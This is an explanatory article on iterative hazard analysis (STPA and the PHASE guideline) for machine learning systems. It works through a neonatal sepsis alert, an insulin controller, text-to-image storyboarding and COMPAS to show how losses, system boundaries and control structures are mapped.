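# Iterative hazard analysis for machine learning systems: mapping people, organisations and models as capabilities change

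## What hazard analysis is, and why it looks beyond the model

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies, before anyone is harmed, which states of a system could lead to harm and what would cause them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who developed much of its modern theory, describes it in *An STPA Primer* (2013) as "investigating an accident before it happens". Builders of nuclear plants and passenger aircraft have relied on it for decades, but developers of machine learning systems have been slower to adopt it and have mostly examined datasets and models one at a time.

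A medical alert system shows why a good model does not guarantee safety. Researchers in the Netherlands are designing a system to warn clinicians of late-onset sepsis in preterm infants, a life-threatening response to infection that begins some days after birth. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) uses it as one of three cases for PHASE, a guideline that adapts hazard analysis to AI. A linear regression model estimates the likelihood of sepsis before any clinician suspects it, the alert prompts staff to start diagnostic tests early, and a clinician makes the final decision.

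Even if the model scores well on the records of past patients, a physician who does not understand why the alarm sounded may order the wrong laboratory test or make the wrong diagnosis, and an infant may die despite a correct alarm. Overtrust can do the same harm, because even an accurate model misses some infants, and a physician who treats the absence of an alarm as proof of health will miss them too. Rismani and colleagues derived the misread alarm scenario from their analysis, not from a recorded death.

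Scoring the model on past records is a component test, which evaluates one part alone. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 industry practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. They criticise treating accuracy on a test set as the target, when it is at best a proxy for certain risks. Accuracy still matters, because a model that missed most cases would be dangerous whoever read its output. But the test does not cover the physician, the night staffing or the hospital's rule on when staff must follow the alert. These belong to the sociotechnical system, which is the people, organisations, rules and technical parts that together produce an outcome.

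### Losses, hazards and the line around the system

Hazard analysis starts from losses, which are any outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of patient records. This definition comes from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a practical manual for the method that most of this subject is based on. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with worst-case surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss.

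The *Handbook* uses a nuclear power plant to show why the second definition needs its clause about surroundings. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how near the next town is. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the town, but they can control the release. So the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. The wind lies outside the system boundary, which encloses the parts over which the analyst's side has some control. For the sepsis alert, a hazard would be that an infant with sepsis goes without the right test. How fast the infection then spreads is outside the boundary, like the wind.

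A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state. Flight itself is not a hazard, although an aircraft in flight could arguably have an accident in bad enough conditions, because designers want aircraft to fly.

People trained in older methods often write down a failure instead of a hazard. In this vocabulary, "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. The distinction matters because the starting point determines which causes the analyst looks for. Two aircraft can come too close because a radio broke, because a controller gave a wrong instruction, or because a correct instruction came late. An analyst who starts with "radio failure" will find only the reasons radios fail. Similarly, an analyst who starts with "the model misclassifies an infant" will look for causes of misclassification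 and miss the physician who misread a correct alarm.

### Reliable parts and safe systems

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specification for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. People confuse the two because they often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

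The Mars Polar Lander is a case of a reliable part in an unsafe system. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled contact with the ground. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software met its requirements when it registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

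A part can fail without causing harm. Suppose the sepsis alert loses its connection to the hospital database and clearly shows that it is out of service, while the ward keeps observing every infant as usual. Nobody is worse off than before the alert was installed. Engineers call a design fail-safe if it breaks down into a safe state, but here the safety comes partly from the ward. If the hospital had cut its night rounds because it had the alert, the same breakdown would leave infants unwatched.

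In engineering, a failure means not meeting a requirement, so the lander's software did not fail, even though no one wanted the engines off at that height. Similarly, if a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, we do not say that the brakes failed. The distinction matters because the remedy depends on it. Calling the lander's loss a software failure suggests making the software more reliable, but software that carried out the same requirement more reliably would still have crashed the craft. Leveson writes, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She adds that the two sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause more damage.

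### The older method: listing how parts fail

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) goes back to military engineering in the 1940s, and the engineers of the Apollo programme used it too. It begins from the parts. The analyst lists what each part has to do, or each step if the subject is a process, and then the ways in which each could go wrong, which are the failure modes. Every failure mode gets three scores from 1 to 10, one for the severity of its effect, one for how likely its cause is to occur, and one for detection. The analyst multiplies them:

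risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the highest numbers first. In ordinary practice, a 10 on the detection scale means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. Rismani and colleagues' outline of the seven steps of FMEA describes the scale as running from least to most likely to be noticed, which, taken literally, would raise the number for failures that are easy to catch.

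One failure mode for the feed of laboratory values into the sepsis model is that values stop arriving. With invented scores of 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection, the risk priority number is 120. Engineers add a monitor that flags missing values within minutes, which lowers the detection score to 2 and the risk priority number to 48. This work is useful to a hospital.

The misread alarm fits such a table less well. An analyst could enter "physician orders a test" as a step and "wrong test" as its failure mode, but would then have to score the likelihood of the mistake as a property of the physician, like wear in a valve. Much of that likelihood depends on what the screen shows, what training the hospital gave and how many false alarms sounded earlier that night, so no single row can account for it.

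Behind the table lies an assumption about how a whole relates to its parts. In the opening chapter of the *Handbook*, Leveson lists the conditions under which engineers can study parts singly and then combine the results:

- the parts work independently of one another;
- each behaves in isolation as it does in the whole;
- no feedback loops or other indirect interactions connect them;
- whatever interactions remain can be examined pair by pair.

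She grants that older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions. A clinician and an alert are far from meeting them. The clinician's trust rises and falls with the alert's record, which is a feedback loop, and after a year of working with the alert, the clinician may examine infants somewhat differently.

### From failure to inadequate control

The old assumptions worked least well for software. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out because pumps of the same kind wear out in much the same way, but software does not wear out. In most of the software-related accidents that Leveson reviewed, the software did what its engineers had intended, but that was the wrong thing to do in the circumstances.

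*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) recounts an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. When a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil, the program sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The catalyst had just been added, and the program had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

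Every component worked as specified. A second computer is the usual protection against a part that breaks, but one running the same program would have frozen the same controls. The plant had nothing to keep the cooling matched to the catalyst, such as a line of code, an interlock or an operator with the right instructions.

Leveson built an accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), from cases like this one. It treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the constraints that keep a system out of hazardous states are inadequately enforced. A broken part is one way that enforcement can become inadequate, so STAMP keeps the older causes and adds others. In this view, safety is an emergent property, which means it arises from the interaction of the parts and no single part has it. Leveson gives the example of a valve. An engineer can measure a valve's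 reliability by testing it, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing which plant it is in and what it is there to hold back. Similarly, someone who knows a sepsis model's accuracy can't say whether the model is safe without knowing where and how it is used.

Control here covers interlocks and software, and also training, maintenance schedules, management decisions and government inspection. This lets the analyst include causes that arose years before the event. In 1984, a release of toxic gas at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed at least 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe, but Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes earlier causes. The chemical had to be kept at or below 5 °C. To save money, the plant turned off the refrigeration and usually stored the chemical at nearly 20 °C. Management then raised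 the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11 °C to 20 °C to match, and the plant stopped logging tank temperatures. Each change could look like a small saving on its own, but together they removed the early warning. Leveson concludes that if the pipe had not set off the accident, something else would have.

The case for this way of thinking rests more on examples than on controlled evidence. Much of it comes from Leveson, who invented the model, and accidents are easier to explain after they have happened. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) acknowledges that very few scientific studies compare her method with HAZOP, the technique common in the process industry. The reactor and lander examples do establish a narrower point, that a system can cause a loss even when every part passes its test. Testing the parts is therefore not enough to rule out a loss.

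### Four steps, and two ways of repeating them

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step procedure based on STAMP. First, the analyst agrees with the stakeholders on which losses to prevent, and identifies the system boundary and the hazards. Second, the analyst maps the control structure, which shows who or what constrains whom and what information comes back. Third, the analyst takes each control action on the map, meaning each command or constraint, and asks in what context it would lead to a hazard if given, withheld, mistimed or prolonged. These cases are called unsafe control actions. Fourth, the analyst develops loss scenarios, which explain what could cause an unsafe control action and then a loss, and derives safety requirements from them.

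In the sepsis case, the physician's order for the wrong test is an unsafe control action, and the physician's misunderstanding of the alarm is part of the loss scenario that leads to it. Analysts might then require the alert to display the measurements that raised the score.

Analysts repeat these steps. In the interview study, Rismani and colleagues describe them as iterative across the model of a system and cyclic across its lifecycle. "Model" here means the analyst's map of the system, not the machine learning model.

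Iterative repetition means revising one analysis while the system stays the same. A first map of the sepsis alert might show only a hospital, a physician and an alert. A later version might split the alert into a dataset, a regression model and an alarm threshold, and the analysts might then notice that no one on the map is responsible for setting the threshold. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with at most seven to ten broad hazards and revising the list as later steps reveal new ones.

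In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance based on a quarry where driverless vehicles haul stone, Baumgart and Punnekkat point out that every detail added to the map means more control actions to examine. Their first brainstorming session found 15 unsafe control actions in a deliberately simplified case, in which a person takes over one vehicle by remote control. They also see a limitation that adding detail does not remove by itself. STPA examines one control action at a time, and they think it suits static, self-contained systems better than fleets of machines, where several harmless-looking messages can combine into a dangerous state. Leveson would dispute "static", since her 2004 paper describes a system as a process that adapts continually and must remain safe as it changes. The objection about combinations is harder to answer with the four steps as they stand.

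Hazard analysis has to be repeated because the system changes after the analysis. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, exploded during a restart. Scientists had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. Over the years the composition of the catalyst changed, and nobody repeated the test. Designers and operators still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. Leveson notes that the pressure relief valves and the automatic protection system worked as designed that day.

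Further iterations of the original analysis, however detailed, would not have helped at Moerdijk, because that analysis described a catalyst that was no longer in the reactor. For the sepsis alert, a similar change could be a retrained model, or ward staff learning to ignore an unchanged one. Either change requires a re-analysis, which means repeating the affected steps for the current system.

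## Choosing the losses and the boundary

In the first step of STPA, the analyst chooses the losses and the system boundary (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*). An oversight here is hard to correct later, because the analyst then looks only for commands that could lead to a hazard already on the list.

In aviation, people seldom argue about which losses to choose, since everyone agrees that a crash is unacceptable. The harms from machine learning are more varied, and people dispute many of them. Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE by testing whether STPA would still work under those conditions.

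### The PHASE study and its two versions

The paper examines three systems that use different kinds of machine learning and leave people with different amounts of control. In the sepsis case, a clinician makes the decisions with advice from a linear regression model. In the insulin case, researchers in Canada are developing a controller for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's glucose and injects insulin automatically. The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and no person approves each dose. In the storyboarding case, artists use text-to-image tools, which generate pictures from a written prompt, to sketch a video before shooting it. The artists decide what to ask for and what to keep.

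The three analyses draw on different amounts of information. For the sepsis alert, the lead author met the developer and a data scientist but relied mainly on a published article about the project. For the insulin controller, she met two reinforcement learning researchers regularly for more than half a year (monthly according to the paper, every two weeks according to its appendix). For storyboarding, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, drawing on both artists and model developers.

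Rismani and colleagues chose cases in which they could work closely with developers, so their study shows little about how well the method works when a company does not share its design. Neither medical system was in routine use. The sepsis model ran in shadow mode, producing scores that clinicians did not use for diagnosis, so the analysis of clinical use describes a simulated ward.

The lead author then turned her notes into a guideline for people with no training in system safety. The team tried it out in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and in workshops at Stanford and at FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The feedback helped them refine the guideline, but these sessions did not test whether its users find more hazards than other analysts do.

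In the first version of the paper, posted in October 2024, Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA "readily" applies to AI systems with a few adaptations. The current version still has "readily" in its closing section, but elsewhere they write that STPA needs targeted adaptations, because a linear model, a reinforcement learning agent and an image generator differ so much in opacity, autonomy and output complexity. The newer claim is more modest and means more work for the analyst, who has to decide which questions to change for each kind of model.

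### Three kinds of loss

PHASE ties each loss to something a stakeholder values, so the analyst begins by listing the stakeholders and what each values. The list of losses need not cover every value. In the insulin case, the analysts noted that the patient wants a healthy life with some autonomy and that the primary physician wants to maximise income. Few people would design a medical device to prevent a physician from losing income because patients need fewer appointments.

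The analyst then checks for three kinds of loss. Safety-critical losses are the traditional kind, such as death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses arise when the system does not perform as expected, and include lost time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as a loss of privacy or justice. To find sociotechnical losses, Rismani and colleagues recommend consulting existing regulations and a taxonomy by Shelby and others. The taxonomy has five categories of harm: representational (a system demeans a group), allocative (it distributes opportunities unfairly), quality-of-service (it works worse for some people), interpersonal, and societal.

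| Case | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Death or injury of an infant | Time; the physician's reputation | Patient privacy |
| Insulin controller | Death or injury of the patient | Efficiency; money | Quality of life, including comfort and autonomy |
| Storyboarding | None listed | Efficiency; quality; reputation | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

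The sorting is not quite consistent. The full analysis of the sepsis alert includes a fifth loss, quality, which is missing from the paper's summary. Rismani and colleagues also class a physician's credibility as performance-related but a judge's credibility as an interpersonal harm, which makes it sociotechnical. These inconsistencies matter little, because the labels are there to jog the analyst's memory and no later step depends on them. A single hazard often leads to several kinds of loss anyway. For example, a sepsis model that misses many sick infants wastes time, hurts reputations and may lead to a death.

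STPA has been used to analyse commercial losses since at least 2017. An aircraft example from that year, in slides published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, lists the cost of delayed flights and damage to an airline's reputation alongside death and injury. Hegde, Yako and colleagues include legal losses and lost customer satisfaction in their introduction to the method. The *Handbook*'s definition of a loss was always broad enough to include sociotechnical losses, and PHASE mainly adds a routine for finding them.

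The final list should have four to six losses and never more than ten. PHASE recommends starting with two to six hazards. Short lists keep the work manageable, since the analyst will later check each control action against the hazards. But people may be tempted to shorten the list by merging losses they should keep apart.

### Why the line goes around a process

A system boundary depends on control, so Rismani and colleagues hesitate to draw one around the model itself. Developers choose the training data, the architecture and the metrics, but not what the model learns from the data, which they sometimes do not understand. A boundary around the model alone would contain nobody who could act on the model.

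So they drew the boundaries around processes, three for each case. For the sepsis alert, these are data collection and processing, model development and evaluation, and clinical use. People make decisions in each, such as which measurements to include, how to test the model and when to order a blood culture.

The argument from opacity is weaker for the sepsis alert than for an image generator, because the alert uses a linear regression, a weighted sum of measurements whose weights a developer can read and change. But a boundary around the weights would still leave out the errors in the hospital's records and the physician who orders the test.

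*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats hazards as states inside the system, so the boundary also determines what counts as a hazard. If an analyst moves the boundary, the hazards change, but the losses can stay the same. For example, Rismani and colleagues use the same five losses for all three sepsis boundaries but list different hazards for each.

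The training set, for example, may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis, such as a laboratory test that physicians order only when they are worried. A model trained on this data will partly detect the physicians' worry. It will score well on past records, but on the ward its alarm may come only after the physician has acted. The contaminated training set is the hazard for the people processing the data, but for the clinic it is one cause of the hazard, which is a late diagnosis. Similarly, an excessive insulin dose in a simulation injures nobody, but it is a hazard of the design process because the same model may later control a real pump.

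Besides control, PHASE lets analysts choose a boundary based on how much they know about each part of the system or what regulation or policy requires the analysis to achieve. Choosing by available information is practical but risky. In the storyboarding case, Rismani and colleagues chose their boundaries because those parts of the system had the most public information. The data boundary begins with existing image collections and excludes how the images were gathered, so the analysis will not cover a photographer's objection to the use of her pictures.

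### From losses to hazards: the COMPAS example

The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime and gives judges the score in criminal cases. Rismani and colleagues start with four losses: Northpointe's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. They then draw three boundaries. For each boundary, they consider what the process inside it is supposed to achieve and identify hazards, the states that could lead to one of the losses.

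| Boundary | Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|---|
| A judge uses COMPAS in a criminal trial | The judge misunderstands the prediction | Justice; the judge's credibility |
| | The judge misuses the prediction | Justice; the judge's credibility |
| | The judge misuses the system | None given |
| A team curates data for training and evaluation | The data are not properly anonymised | Northpointe's reputation; privacy |
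| | The data are invalid or incorrect | Northpointe's reputation; justice |
| | The data do not cover specific racial groups | Justice; the judge's credibility |
| Developers build the model | The model cannot predict recidivism accurately | Northpointe's reputation; justice; the judge's credibility |
| | The developers do not understand how the model makes predictions | Northpointe's reputation; justice |

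Linking each hazard to a loss is a useful check, because a hazard with no loss attached, like the judge's misuse of the system, is either too vague or a sign that a loss is missing from the list. The boundary also helps analysts tell hazards from causes. "The model cannot predict accurately" is defensible as a hazard of model development, although it looks like the component failure that Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to start from. An inaccurate model is a bad state for that process to end in, and the developers can do something about it. In the courtroom, the same inaccuracy would be one of several causes.

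The courtroom hazards fit the definition less well because a judge's misunderstanding is a cause. In the sepsis case, the physician's misunderstanding likewise appears both as a hazard and as an explanation of unsafe actions. An analyst who starts with misunderstanding may overlook a judge who understands the score but relies on it after someone has entered the wrong criminal record. A wording closer to the *Handbook* would be "the court detains a defendant on the basis of a wrong or misread score", which covers both cases.

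The list of losses in the COMPAS example also omits safety-critical losses, although analysts using PHASE are supposed to check for death and injury first. A judge may release a defendant because of a low score who then kills someone, or detain a defendant because of a high score who then comes to harm in jail.

### A tool without a single use

COMPAS has one main use, so its boundaries are fairly easy to draw. This is harder for a general-purpose tool, which has no single main use. There is also less guidance for such tools because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI risk-management standards were written for narrow systems.

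An analyst can't tell whether a hazard of a text-to-image tool is controllable without specifying who is using the tool and for what. Rismani and colleagues assume that the user is a filmmaker making a video for a client. If a picture could mislead the people who see it, the filmmaker can discard it or the client can reject it. A boundary around use in general would be too vague to show who could prevent this hazard, because that depends on the user. A teacher might add a caption, while a forger would want the picture to mislead.

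The filmmaker boundary solves this by specifying one use, but the analysis then covers only that use. A company whose tool has millions of users could analyse a few uses separately, but it would have to guess which ones matter.

The company could also draw the boundary around what it controls. Rismani and colleagues use one such boundary, around the integration of the image model with a filter for prompts and a filter for finished pictures. One hazard here is that the system generates an unsafe image, such as one with adult content. The company can control this hazard by setting the filters. But the same nude figure may be harmless in a storyboard and harmful in a fabricated picture of a real person, and a filter that checks only the prompt and the picture may not be able to distinguish the two. This boundary covers hazards the company can control but leaves out the context in which the images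 are used, so a serious analysis of a general-purpose tool probably needs both kinds of boundary.

Another option is to state the hazard without mentioning a use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most advanced AI systems, derives constraints by inverting hazards. One constraint is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This constraint applies to any use, but meeting it requires knowing what the model can do, which is hard to establish for a general-purpose model.

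### When stakeholders disagree about the losses

The analyst needs a list of what stakeholders value, but stakeholders may disagree about what belongs on it. Northpointe's managers might put the company's reputation on the same list as justice, but a defendant whom a court wrongly detained would hardly do so. STPA has no rule for settling such disagreements.

People can also agree on a word but disagree about what it means. One example is "loss of justice", illustrated here with invented numbers for two groups of 100 defendants each. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, 60% of those with a high score and 10% of those with a low score reoffend, so 80 people in group A and 20 in group B have a high score.

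- In group A, 32 of the 50 people who will not reoffend have a high score, or 64%.
- In group B, 8 of the 80 people who will not reoffend have a high score, or 10%.

One stakeholder can call this score fair because a high score means the same thing in both groups. Another can call it unjust because harmless people in group A are over six times as likely to get a high score as those in the other group. Both would accept a list that includes "loss of justice", and they would discover their disagreement only when someone had to write a safety requirement. The analyst would do better to write down two losses, one for each view, and let the stakeholders argue about them at the start.

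Rismani and colleagues accept that people disagree about losses. They think that formally stating the losses at the start of STPA gets stakeholders to discuss which harms to prioritise and makes them face the need for a consensus. They contrast this with current practice, in which company policy and informal conversations among a few invited people shape the choice of harms to prevent. When nobody records those conversations, outsiders have little basis for challenging the choice.

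A written list also makes it much easier for other people to notice what is missing than an accuracy figure does, though they may not find every gap. A reader can see that the COMPAS list has no entry for death or injury, and that the storyboarding list has none for the people whose pictures went into the training data.

But this only works if someone with a different view reads the list, because the people who wrote it will probably miss what they missed before. Analysts usually consult designers, managers, operators and other direct stakeholders. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) proposes adding indirect stakeholders with a commitment to the public interest. Rismani and colleagues also warn that a poor analysis can give third parties false assurance, and a neat list of six losses could easily do that.

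## Mapping control among people, organisations and models

After recording the losses, hazards and boundaries, the analyst draws the control structure, a map of who or what constrains whom. Leveson and Thomas define it as a model of the system built from feedback control loops. An effective structure keeps the system out of hazardous states, and drawing one lets the analyst check whether anyone can do that.

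### What a control loop contains

Each loop joins a controller to a controlled process. The controller is a person, an organisation or a technical part that constrains the behaviour of the controlled process. When a clinician treats an infant for sepsis, the clinician is the controller and the infant is the controlled process. The prescription is a control action, and the infant's heart rate, temperature and laboratory results are feedback. In his tutorial slides, Thomas distinguishes control actions, which a controller gives to affect a process, from feedback, which it uses to monitor the process.

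The controller has a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the information the controller holds about what it controls, whether as a person's mental model or encoded in a machine. The control algorithm is the procedure for choosing an action based on that information. For the sepsis alert, the process model is the regression's estimate of how likely the infant is to have sepsis, and the control algorithm is the rule that sounds an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold.

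Separating the rule a person follows from what they believe about the situation helps to locate a fault. A clinician may follow a good rule, such as ordering a blood culture whenever sepsis seems likely, and still miss a case because she believes that an infant with no alarm must be healthy. More training in the rule would not help her, because the fault is in her belief.

On the diagram, control actions point down and feedback points up, so a box's vertical position indicates its authority. A box can be both a controller and a controlled process. For example, an aircraft's automation commands the physical systems below it and takes commands from the flight crew above it.

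The arrows show what information can pass and omit the equipment that carries it. A command to a remotely piloted aircraft may travel through a button, an encoder, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but the first map needs only one arrow from pilot to aircraft. An arrow means that a way of giving the command exists or will exist. It doesn't show whether anyone will give the command in time or follow it.

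Rismani and colleagues list four conditions that a controller's process model has to specify. They also work as a test of whether a controller can do its job:

- a goal, including the limits within which the controller must achieve it;
- actions that can steer the process towards the goal;
- observation of the process, with the information arriving in time to choose an action;
- a model of how the process works and how the controller's own actions affect it.

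A clinician on the neonatal ward has the goal of treating sepsis early without giving antibiotics needlessly, since they have side effects. She can act by ordering tests and prescribing, and her years of training give her a mental model of the disease. Observation is the weak point, because the symptoms of late-onset sepsis resemble those of other conditions in newborns, and a blood culture shows the disease only when it is quite advanced. So clinicians often prescribe on suspicion. The alert is an attempt to improve observation and gives them no new treatment.

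### Why information alone is not control

Most of the information that people on a ward pass to one another is not control. For example, while the sepsis model was in development, physicians worked with the data scientist to make it clinically sensible. Rismani and colleagues draw this as a horizontal arrow, meaning an input, because the physicians' advice does not constrain what the data scientist does.

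To decide whether one party controls another, Leveson and Thomas look at whether it makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, supervises the other party and has authority to intervene. They do not count a message as a control action just because it changes what the receiver does. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control, but cannot order the air traffic controllers to do anything.

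One party can control another without always being obeyed. Pilots may disobey air traffic control when safety demands it, but air traffic control is still the controller. Likewise, a physician who breaks hospital protocol for a good reason remains under the hospital's authority.

The distinction matters because the next step of STPA examines each control action in turn. If every message counted as a control action, the list would be too long to manage and it would be less clear who was responsible for what. For example, a physician who once suggested a measurement would appear to share control over the model's features, although the data scientist chose them.

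An occasional mistake does little damage, however. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst who draws a control action as feedback will not ask in the third step what happens if it is missing or late, but the same case will turn up in the fourth step, which covers missing and late feedback.

### The sepsis map, link by link

Rismani and colleagues drew three separate maps for the alert, one for each boundary. None includes hospital management, which appears only in their list of stakeholders. The map here joins the three and adds management at the top. Its links to management are illustrative, because the alert was not yet in routine use and no hospital had written a policy for it.

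Mapping is easiest when it starts at the bottom, with the infant. The clinician orders blood cultures, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. Rismani and colleagues give the medical laboratory its own box because the clinician sends it orders. A simpler map can treat the laboratory as part of the path that carries information back from the infant, just as the satellite is part of the path to the remotely piloted aircraft.

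The development team controls the model. The team selects the model type and features, tunes the hyperparameters (settings that people or software choose before training) and simulates how the model would behave over time. It receives test scores and simulation results as feedback.

The data team controls the dataset. It decides which infants to include, picks the clinical variables, labels each infant as a sepsis case or a control, and balances the two groups. Rismani and colleagues split this work between a collection team and a processing team, with a hospital database manager as a third controller. In this project the two teams were the same people. Separate boxes for them still make sense because each box represents a role. If a hospital later gave the roles to different people, they would need a way to communicate.

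A dataset does not control a model, because it has no goal and makes no decisions. An analyst might still draw a control action from one to the other, since training data limit what a model can learn. Rismani and colleagues instead treat the dataset as an input to model selection. If the data constrain the model badly, the people who can act on the problem are in the data and development teams.

| Link | Constraint going down | Information coming back |
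|---|---|---|
| Hospital management to development team | Permission to run the alert; privacy and performance requirements | Validation results; notice of changes to the model |
| Hospital management to clinician | Policy on following the alert; training; staffing | Incident reports; comparisons of alarms with diagnoses |
| Development team to data team | Which data the model needs, and from which infants | Known gaps and errors in the records |
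| Data team to dataset | Inclusion criteria; variables; labels; balancing | Descriptive statistics; results of inspections |
| Development team to model | Features; hyperparameters; alarm threshold | Test scores; simulation results |
| Clinician to infant | Tests; diagnosis; treatment | Vital signs; examination; laboratory results |

The link between model and clinician is not in the table because its direction depends on the hospital's policy.

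An analyst can now check each controller against the four conditions. The development team sets the alarm threshold, but its feedback from the model comes only from past records and simulations. The map shows no feedback to the team about what clinicians do after an alarm. If clinicians began to ignore the alarms, management might learn of it from incident reports, but the development team would not. The analyst has found this gap before examining any unsafe actions, and the remedy is to add a feedback path from the ward to the development team.

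Leveson and Thomas describe other flaws that the diagram sometimes makes obvious. Feedback may go to someone who has no power to act on it, or two controllers may be able to give conflicting commands with no way to notice. A nurse who sees the alarm go off every time a sensor slips would be an example of the first flaw. But Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents off the clinical map to keep it simple, so their version would not show that flaw.

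Feedback that nobody has thought of yet is harder to spot. Leveson and Thomas find it by working backwards from responsibilities. In their aircraft example, the flight crew must disable the automatic brake unit if it malfunctions. The crew therefore need to know when it is malfunctioning, so the design needs a fault signal. The same reasoning applies on the ward. If the alert stops working, clinicians must go back to observing infants without it, so they need to know that it has stopped. They cannot tell this from silence, because a working alert is also silent when the infant is well. The alert therefore needs a separate signal to show that it is running.

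### When advice becomes an order

Rismani and colleagues drew two maps of the same alert in clinical use. In the first, physicians may use the alert or ignore it. The physician is at the top and receives the alarm as feedback, and the two main control actions are ordering a blood culture and treating the infant. In the second, the hospital requires physicians to use the alert, so the alert is above the physician and its alarm becomes a third control action. The regression's weights and threshold could be identical in both.

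In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues change the second step of STPA mainly by telling analysts to treat control relationships as dependent on context, because an AI component can be a controlled process in one setting and a controller in another.

The analyst has to ask different questions depending on whether the alarm is advice or an order. If it is advice, the physician needs an accurate mental model of it, including what it measures and how often it is wrong. If it is an order, the alarm itself has to meet the four conditions, and it does so poorly because it can observe only the measurements it receives. A physician can see that a sensor has come loose or that an infant has just had a procedure that would explain a racing heart. Under a strict policy, the physician cannot act on that knowledge unless the hospital lets them override the alarm and record why.

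The alert's place at the top of the second map is debatable. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria, control involves supervision and authority, and the alert has no authority of its own. Hospital management has that authority and has used it to make physicians follow the alert. With management on the map, the alert moves to the middle, like an aircraft's automation between the crew and the brakes. This version is better for assigning responsibility because, if physicians have to follow a false alarm and the treatment causes harm, the map shows that management made the rule and can change it.

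Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes about who controls whom seldom affect the results much, while Rismani and colleagues call it essential to capture changing roles at this stage. Both can be right. An analyst will find that an alarm comes too late whether they classify it as a control action or as feedback. But they can much more easily miss who may overrule the alarm, and who answers for the outcome, if the map shows only one arrangement of roles.

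A ward's written policy may not be enough to determine which arrangement it has. Rismani and colleagues note that the order of the hierarchy can also change with patterns of use. If the alert is optional under the policy, but a junior physician on a busy night expects to have to justify every alert she ignores, she will probably follow all of them. The analyst should then draw the compulsory version too, even though no rule requires her to follow the alerts.

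### A machine that sets doses and a filter that blocks pictures

The insulin controller's role is more settled because its reinforcement learning agent is a controller by design, regardless of clinic policy. The agent sets how much insulin to deliver and when, the pump delivers it, and a continuous glucose monitor sends readings back to the agent.

On the map, Rismani and colleagues found no direct feedback from the patient to the agent or the pump. Everything the agent receives comes through the glucose monitor, so a patient who feels faint, or who knows she is about to run for a train, has no way to tell the agent. If the monitor slips or gives a wrong reading, nobody in this loop is there to correct it.

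Some of the labels on this map are open to question. Rismani and colleagues list the patient as a human controller, although they say the patient takes no active part in control. They also count glucose monitoring as a control action, whereas Leveson and Thomas would call it feedback. They describe the agent's reward model as its control algorithm, but in reinforcement learning the reward defines what the agent should achieve, so it fits better under the goal. The agent's learned policy is the rule that picks each dose. The distinction between reward and policy matters in practice because a badly chosen goal and a badly learned policy need different repairs.

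Widening the boundary brings people back into the map. In the map of patient care, a physician decides whether to prescribe the artificial pancreas, and so whether to let the agent choose doses. A caregiver can also intervene.

In the text-to-image case, people are one step further from each decision. Classifiers filter the prompts and the finished pictures, and developers choose the threshold for each classifier. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful pictures but also more harmless ones. The filters then apply these thresholds to each case without the developers' involvement.

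The paper's main text classes these filters as controlled processes, while its appendix calls them automated controllers. Both labels apply because developers constrain the filter, and the filter constrains what the user can make. An analyst who treated the filter only as a controlled process would overlook the filmmaker whose legitimate prompt it refuses. Treating it only as a controller could lead the analyst to blame the filter for a threshold that a person chose.

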